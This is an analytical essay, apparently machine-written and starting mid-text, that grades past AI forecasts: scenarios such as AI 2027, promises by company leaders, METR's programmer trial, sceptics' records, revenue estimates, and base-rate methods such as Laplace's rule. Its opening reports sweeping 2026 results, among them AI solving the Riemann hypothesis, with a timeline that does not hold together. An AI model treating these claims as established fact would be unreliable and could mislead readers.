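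AI solved one of them in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems. In 2024 the researchers had forecast a wait of 30 years, but it took two. Their forecast was therefore 28 years too late, with a delay ratio of 2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.07. On the strict reading, Simon's 1957 forecast that a machine would produce an important theorem was 59 years too early, with a ratio of 6.9.

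LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also included a question about the Millennium problems. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by December 2027, which earns a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. He had expected a wide gap between exam problems with known answers and real discoveries. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one during 2025. He was nine months too early, but his score of (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 is much better than Todd's, because Todd was nearly certain that it wouldn't happen.

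Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did better than either. In 2025 he thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called this "pure fantasy".

### Two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like" came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it as a story, choosing the most plausible continuation year by year, and did not expect every detail to come true. Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

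He was right about the technology's general direction. He foresaw chatbots that earned enough by 2023 to cover training costs of over $100 million. He also foresaw models that wrote "notes to self" before answering, and a shift by 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work for longer in organised groups. He expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026, when hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots. The real number is over a billion. He predicted that American restrictions on chip sales to China would come in 2024, two years later than they did.

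His worst miss was predicting that AI propaganda would become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would use separate internets by 2026. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and he thought companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, follows the same method but contains many more numbers. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that reality was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a delay ratio of about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65). The scenario had predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted.

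By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. Some of that improvement may come from the scoring, because the group had dropped some old forecasts about computing power and its mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the one it missed on SWE-Bench. The group also acknowledged that it had greatly overestimated public concern about AI, and that China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

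The group is grading its own forecasts, and the result depends on how it combines the numbers. Averaging the individual forecasts in February, instead of averaging by category, would have given 75 per cent. The result for METR's time horizons ranged from 66 to 104 per cent of the predicted pace, because the graph the group originally published contained an error.

In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August the group thought reality was well behind that, but the gap has probably narrowed. After METR's October assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated the effect on AI progress at a factor of 1.7. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, the scenario was nearly right.

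None of this tests the scenario's central forecasts of a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors presented 2027 as the most likely year for the coder, but their median at the time was about 2028.

### Promises by company leaders

The forecasts that failed most clearly were about self-driving cars. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and none did. In 2019 he said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Seven years later no company has close to that many, so the delay ratio is at least 7. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In 2022 it closed the company developing its self-driving system.

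Leaders have done somewhat better on software, though their deadlines were still too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* scores this as false "in the relevant sense", arguing that lines of code are a poor measure of who is doing the work. It also scores Musk's 2024 forecast, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, as mostly false. Musk later moved the date to 2026 "for sure", a deadline that has not yet passed.

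By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed one hit and four misses among prominent forecasts that had resolved. The hit was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the misses can't count as a failed forecast because Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Minsky in 1961, said only what "may" happen. Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce.

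Some ambitious forecasts came true. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, said that models would be able to work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours on METR's measure, though only at a 50 per cent success rate. At 80 per cent reliability, the best model reached about three hours in May.

As a rough correction, Todd suggests expecting six to 18 months when company leaders say six. That delay ratio of between 1 and 3 would have worked well for AI software over the past 18 months but badly for cars.

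### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 tasks from those projects, and METR decided at random whether the programmers could use AI on each one. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Economists expected a cut of 39 per cent, and machine-learning researchers expected 38 per cent.

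The programmers had expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Even after finishing, they believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

These experts knew the work, had tried the tools, and were forecasting the present, yet they predicted a speed-up when the tools slowed them down. Their error also casts doubt on surveys in which employees estimate their own speed-up. But the result applies to experts working on code they knew very well, using the AI of early 2025.

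METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found that AI gave expert programmers speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered underestimates. The original forecasts were right about the direction but a year early, and the speed-up was probably still smaller than the economists had expected.

### Forecasts that the boom would end

Predictions of a new downturn have been common since at least 2018, when the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski published a widely read blog post, *AI winter is well on its way*. He compared the downturn to a stock-market crash, certain to come but impossible to date. The forecast can't be scored because it has no deadline, but anyone who left the field because of it would have missed an enormous expansion. Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that investment in AI infrastructure is on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion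 in 2026.

In 2025 the AI researcher François Chollet suggested that the AI bubble would burst in 2026, adding that what cannot go on forever eventually stops. With less than a month left in 2026, the bubble has not burst.

The most thorough check of a sceptic's record is the programmer Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Zitron is a writer who has argued for years that the AI industry is close to collapse. Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read the original posts and removed predictions that couldn't be tested. He concluded that Zitron had been wrong, and for bad reasons, on nearly every prediction that had resolved.

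In November 2024, Zitron said that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 22 per cent at Meta, 17 per cent at Microsoft and 15 per cent at Google's parent company. Zitron also said that someone at Google should lose their job for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of 2025, but it reached 750 million. He argued in 2024 that language models could not improve much further because they would never make things up less often than they already did.

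Luu deliberately left out one forecast that looks like a failure. Zitron had predicted that within two years OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Because OpenAI expected to spend more than it earned, that forecast could hardly fail. Luu also notes that Zitron later made fewer dated predictions, having decided that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu expects that his post contains errors. One critic's record is also weak evidence about sceptics in general.

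Other sceptical forecasts did well. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of demanding tasks by the end of 2025, and none did. Most forecasters, including optimists such as Todd, also expected little visible effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. The sceptics have been most wrong about whether models would keep improving and whether people would pay for them.

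### Errors by subject

Revenue forecasts have sometimes been too high, but more often too low. All figures below are *annualised*, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Forecast | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
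| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024: mid-2026 | $100 billion | About $60 billion for the best company, in spring 2026 |

AI Digest's forecasters started from a figure that was several months old, but that explains only part of their error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. The comments on *How did Leopold do* treat revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, even though he was off by less than a factor of two. His forecast of $520 billion in investment in 2026 was too low.

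Some workplace forecasts have underestimated how much people would use AI, while others have overestimated how much it would help. LEAP's panel expected AI to assist with about 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. The programmers in METR's trial expected AI to save them time, but they took longer when they used it.

Forecasts that AI would replace an occupation have done worse. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals still employ large numbers of radiologists. Programs became good at finding particular problems in scans, but radiologists also have to handle unusual cases, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

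The few resolved forecasts about physical tasks were mostly too optimistic, including those about laundry, robotaxis and chip factories. A company can give every customer a better language model within days, but cars and factories have to be built, and a car that works 99 per cent of the time is not safe. Kokotajlo disputes that he generally underestimates the difficulty of physical tasks, pointing out that his 2021 essay predicted no self-driving cars in 2026. That forecast was too pessimistic, since driverless taxis had opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

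## How much weight the old record deserves

The usual argument for discounting today's AI timelines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts used to forecast that human-level AI would arrive soon.
2. Those forecasts failed.
3. Today's experts forecast in much the same way.
4. So human-level AI will not arrive soon.

Some experts made such forecasts, but Michie's 1972 poll suggests that the typical researcher was more cautious than Simon, Minsky or Good. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because many had learned from the earlier failures.

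Today's forecasters know about those failures too, which makes them less like their predecessors. Open Philanthropy noted a similar difference between its staff and the specialists in Philip Tetlock's early studies of political forecasting. Many of its staff knew the results of those studies and had trained in calibration, which few if any of the specialists had done. A forecaster who knows about past over-optimism may already have chosen a later date because of it, in which case moving the date back further for the same reason counts the evidence twice.

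The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ridiculed a similar argument about safety, that because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be safe, AI will be safe too. A failed forecast shows that forecasts can fail, but how far it should lower confidence in the next one depends on how often such forecasts fail and on what experts would be saying if AI were close.

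### Counting the booms that did not collapse

People usually cite the forecasts of the 1960s and early 1980s because downturns followed them. Examples chosen for their bad outcomes can't show how common such outcomes are.

Financial bubbles raise the same problem, because a list of famous ones would suggest that every boom ends in a crash. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, avoided this by first identifying sharp rises in the share prices of whole industries and only then checking what followed. Of the 40 such booms they found since 1928, 21 (53 per cent) ended in a crash, according to the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then kept rising for another three years. Nobody remembers this as a bubble because no crash followed, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible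 to Identify Bubbles?* (2017).

Greenwood and colleagues found that a crash was much more likely after a sharp rise in stock prices, although returns after such a rise were not unusually low on average. The volatility of the prices and the number of new shares companies issued helped to forecast a crash. The equivalent for AI is to look at how today's forecasters reason instead of counting past AI winters.

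A fair base rate for bold forecasts about computing would also include the ones that came true, such as Claude Shannon's 1961 forecast of much smaller components and the speech-recognition targets of 1971. No complete list of AI forecasts, both right and wrong, seems to exist.

The failure rate of past forecasts of human-level AI does not help predict when it will arrive, because every deadline that passes before then is a miss. All the deadlines that had passed by December 2026 will have been misses whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130. The old forecasts can still show how readily experts say "soon" when AI is not close, which affects how much to trust their forecasts now.

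### How many separate failures there were

The best-known early forecasters made more than a dozen wrong forecasts between them, but many of these errors were not independent. Most of the forecasters underestimated the same obstacles, so when one was wrong, the others probably were too.

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

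Here *n* is the number of forecasts and *r* is the average correlation between their outcomes. If *r* is 0.5, fourteen forecasts are worth about two independent ones (14 ÷ 7.5), and if *r* is 0.2, they are worth about four. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, so both values are guesses.

If forecasts of this kind fail half the time, fourteen independent failures in a row would happen about once in 16,000 times, and anyone who saw them should conclude that the true failure rate is much higher. Two in a row would happen one time in four, so they would be much weaker evidence of a higher rate.

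Forecasts from the boom of the early 1980s add little to the record on human-level AI, because they were mostly about narrow products. That record comes almost entirely from a single episode, from 1956 to 1973.

Today's forecasts also share sources. In 2015 Muehlhauser found it a bit interesting that simple extrapolations of computing power agreed so closely with expert opinion. But he warned that the two were not fully independent, because many experts had probably seen Hans Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations. Many forecasters in 2026 start from METR's time-horizon chart, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

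### What an unreliable expert's word is worth

Suppose a reader gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and then hears experts predict that it will. Suppose also that experts would make that prediction 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 50 per cent of the time if it were false.

In 1,000 situations like this, AI would arrive within ten years in 200, and experts would have predicted it in 180 of those. They would also have predicted it in 400 of the other 800. They would therefore be right in 180 of the 580 cases where they predict it, so their forecast should raise the reader's estimate from 20 to 31 per cent.

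Now suppose the reader concludes from the old record that experts say "soon" in 80 per cent of the cases where it is false. The false alarms rise from 400 to 640, and the estimate becomes 180 ÷ 820, or 22 per cent. This removes most of the increase, but the estimate is still slightly above where it started.

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 for the better experts and 0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1 for the worse ones. Experts who said "soon" equally often whether AI was close or far away would have a ratio of 1, and their forecasts would leave the reader's estimate at 20 per cent. The forecasts would lower that estimate only if experts said "soon" more often when AI was far away than when it was close.

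A poor record also weakens the evidence from experts who say "not soon". In the same example, that forecast would lower the estimate to 5 per cent (20 ÷ 420) if it came from the better experts, but only to 11 per cent (20 ÷ 180) if it came from the worse ones.

The false-alarm rate of 80 per cent fits the famous forecasters of the 1960s much better than it fits ordinary researchers. In Michie's poll, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within twenty years, so at most 27 per cent expected them within ten. Using 27 per cent as the false-alarm rate instead would raise the reader's estimate to 45 per cent.

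But ordinary researchers can also fail to say "soon" when it is true. Those surveyed in 2022 gave eight milestones less than a 10 per cent chance of being reached as early as they were. If researchers said "soon" only 45 per cent of the time when it was true, the ratio would be 0.45 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 1.7 and the estimate would be 29 per cent.

More experts help only if they reach their views independently. Ten independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise the reader's probability from 20 per cent to 99 per cent. If all ten had read the same forecast and repeated it, the probability should rise only to 31 per cent.

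### Seventy years without success

Another approach ignores what experts say and starts from how long the field has gone without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* begins by treating every possible daily probability as equally likely. Applied to AI, it gives the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years of failure, as

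1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

The chance of success within the next ten years is 10 ÷ (*n* + 11). The table counts years from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956.

| Year | Years without success | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 17 | 5.3% | 36% |
| 1988 | 32 | 2.9% | 23% |
| 2026 | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |

Laplace's rule of succession gives absurdly high probabilities at first. In 1956 it would have given human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a short essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, shows that the rule would also have given the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, a 50 per cent chance of collapsing in its first year.

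The answer can also depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67 per cent chance of another quiet decade, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil correct for this with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*), which gives the chance that an event won't happen in the next *t* years if it hasn't happened in the past *T*. For AI, with *T* at seventy years, the formula gives a 12.5 per cent chance of success in the next ten years, almost the same as in the table. After that long, the choice of unit hardly changes the result, though the over-optimistic start still affects it.

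In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson replaced the 50 per cent with a guess based on other fields, and his central guess gave the first year of AI research a 1 in 300 chance of success. His comparisons included 11 ambitious scientific and technical efforts that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, and well-known mathematical conjectures, about one in 170 of which had been resolved each year. He called all his comparisons fairly weak.

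With that starting guess, the yearly chance of success after *n* failed years is 1 ÷ (300 + *n*), or 1 in 370 today. Seventy years of failure have therefore lowered it by only about a fifth. Almost all the pessimism comes from the starting guess, because someone who already expected the work to take centuries learns little from seven decades without success.

A year of work in the 1960s, with few researchers and slow computers, was also a much smaller attempt at human-level AI than a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore ran the calculation two other ways, counting a new attempt for each 1 per cent increase first in the total research done so far, and then in the computation used for the largest AI system. His central estimates of the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036 were 4 per cent counting years, 8 per cent counting research and 15 per cent counting computation. Combining them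 gave about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

The starting date matters too. Around 2000, a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's. If only the years since then count as serious attempts, most of the early failures are excluded. With his most optimistic first-year chance of success, this starting date gives a 12 to 28 per cent chance by 2036, depending on what counts as an attempt.

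Davidson's estimates need updating. He calculated that his 8 per cent estimate would fall to 4.6 per cent if human-level AI had not arrived by 2025, which it had not. But his conservative case assumed the most expensive training run would reach $100 million by 2036, and developers passed that in 2023. Faster growth in spending means that more attempts have already failed, which lowers the estimate, but also that more will be made in the coming years, which raises it.

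A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, objected that talk of a "first trial" at building AI makes no sense. Davidson accepts that research is not really a series of identical attempts. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about fifty years, its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of his simpler model's.

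A bigger problem is that both Laplace's rule and Davidson's method leave out direct evidence of progress. Suppose a city has been building a bridge for nine years and only the last span is missing. Laplace's rule gives it a 9 per cent chance of opening next year (1 ÷ 11), but anyone who can see the bridge should ignore the rule. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes the same point about predicting whether the sun will rise, since people now understand the physics. Davidson left such evidence out deliberately. He offered his figures as a starting point for people who had yet to look at what AI could do, and acknowledged that some readers would consider the missing evidence the most important.

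People disagree about how well they can judge the distance AI still has to cover. If the length of tasks that AI can complete is a good measure of that distance, then starting estimates of 8 or 12 per cent are much too low. If longer tasks are progress only in the way that climbing a tree is progress towards the moon, those estimates deserve more weight.

### Multiplying today's dates

One could correct today's forecasts by multiplying the wait that forecasters expect by an old delay ratio. The table uses 1.5, the median for RAND's automation panel, and 4.0, the ratio for Simon's chess forecast. The coding milestone comes from the AI Futures Project's August forecasts.

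| Forecast | Even-chance date | Wait × 1.5 | Wait × 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026: coding milestone | November 2027 | Mid-2028 | 2031 |
| Lifland, August 2026: coding milestone | January 2030 | Autumn 2031 | 2040 |
| Leading AI scientists, 2014: machines can do most professions | 2050 | 2068 | 2158 |

Multiplying each forecast's time horizon by four delays the boldest forecaster's date by less than four years and the most cautious group's by more than a century. A correction for over-optimism should delay the boldest forecasts most.

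Lengthening forecasts by a fixed ratio would also have made many recent ones worse. In a 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to match the top students in the Putnam mathematics contest by 2027. Multiplying that five-year wait by 1.5 gives 2029 or 2030, but AI reached that level in 2025. All nine milestones in the survey that could be scored came earlier than forecast, so any ratio above 1 would have increased the error on each. But a large multiplier would have improved forecasts for self-driving cars.

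Multiplying makes sense when the old ratios are close together and come from similar people forecasting similar things. If a builder's last ten kitchens each took about one and a half times as long as promised, a customer should multiply the next promised time by 1.5, unless the builder has already added the extra time.

The AI Futures Project comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it has scored its own recent forecasts. Applying the delay ratio of 1.1 to 1.4 from its August review of *AI 2027* to Lifland's date gives a range of May 2030 to May 2031. This adjustment may count the delay twice, since the group has revised its models since it wrote the scenario.

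Old ratios are more useful for checking whether a forecaster's range is wide enough. Kokotajlo's 90 per cent date for the coding milestone, April 2030, is 2.9 times as far away as his even-chance date, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a higher delay ratio. Two of RAND's ten forecasts, for translation and household robots, exceeded 2.9. Ten forecasts are not many, but they suggest that his range is a little narrow. Lifland's range runs to 2070, nearly 13 times as far away as his even-chance date, so it allows for an error much larger than Simon's on chess.

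### A fall in funding is not a stall in ability

AI kept progressing in some areas when funding fell, although people who cite the AI winters as evidence about timelines often treat a loss of money as a loss of progress. Chess programs improved through both downturns, from club level in 1967 to beating the world champion in 1997. During the long slump after the late 1980s, American banks began using neural networks to read cheques, and a vehicle steered itself most of the way across the United States. In the early 1980s, by contrast, expert systems attracted heavy funding while researchers made little headway on giving machines everyday knowledge.

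Predicting that investors will lose money on AI is therefore different from predicting that AI will stop improving. Judging by the share-price study, a crash after a steep boom is roughly as likely as not. That is a reason to be careful with AI shares, but not an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

Funding affects timelines through the price of computing. Davidson assumed that this price would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, so a developer with a frozen budget could use a hundred times as much computation by the end of that period. If the developer cut its budget by 90 per cent, it would take eight years to regain its old level of computation. Better methods would shorten the delay, while a collapse in spending on new chip factories would lengthen it. A severe downturn could therefore delay timelines by years, but it would have to last a very long time to delay them by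 half a century.

### The case for heavy weight and the case for light

The old record deserves heavy weight if forecasters still have no real way to tell when human-level AI will come. Muehlhauser suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will appear generally say 10 to 50 years, because an earlier date seems unreasonable and a later one overconfident. In 2015, he judged from a chart of forecasts that the median date had been getting later by about one year per year. If forecasters always predict the same wait, their dates contain almost no information about AI.

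The timing of the early optimism is also a reason to doubt expert forecasts. Researchers were boldest in the 1960s, when the field was furthest from its goal, and much quieter in the 1980s and 1990s. If that were a general pattern, a forecast of "soon" would be evidence that AI was far away. In the likelihood-ratio example, the estimate falls below 20 per cent only if this is true. But this is only one episode, and in the 2020s experts' predicted dates have moved closer as AI has improved.

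One argument for giving the old record little weight is that the early attempts were small. The AI scientist Stuart Russell, whom Muehlhauser quotes, observed around 2015 that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. Spending has since grown enormously. A failure on a small budget with slow computers is weak evidence about a much larger effort. Forecasters also now have hundreds of recent results to learn from, and in language, programming and mathematics most large errors have been underestimates of progress.

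The old record deserves little weight in judging forecasts about software and mathematics. It matters more for physical work, where forecasts are still mostly too early, and for the assumption that a system that excels at software and mathematics will soon manage the rest of intellectual work. An expert's date alone should shift a reader's estimate very little in either direction, because the evidence behind the date matters much more than the expert's confidence.

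People who cite the old record may not base their own timelines on it. In conversation, Muehlhauser sometimes seemed to change people's minds about how much past wrong forecasts mattered, but they rarely changed their overall estimates. He suspected that their estimates had never depended on the reasons they discussed, and that the same might be true of his own.
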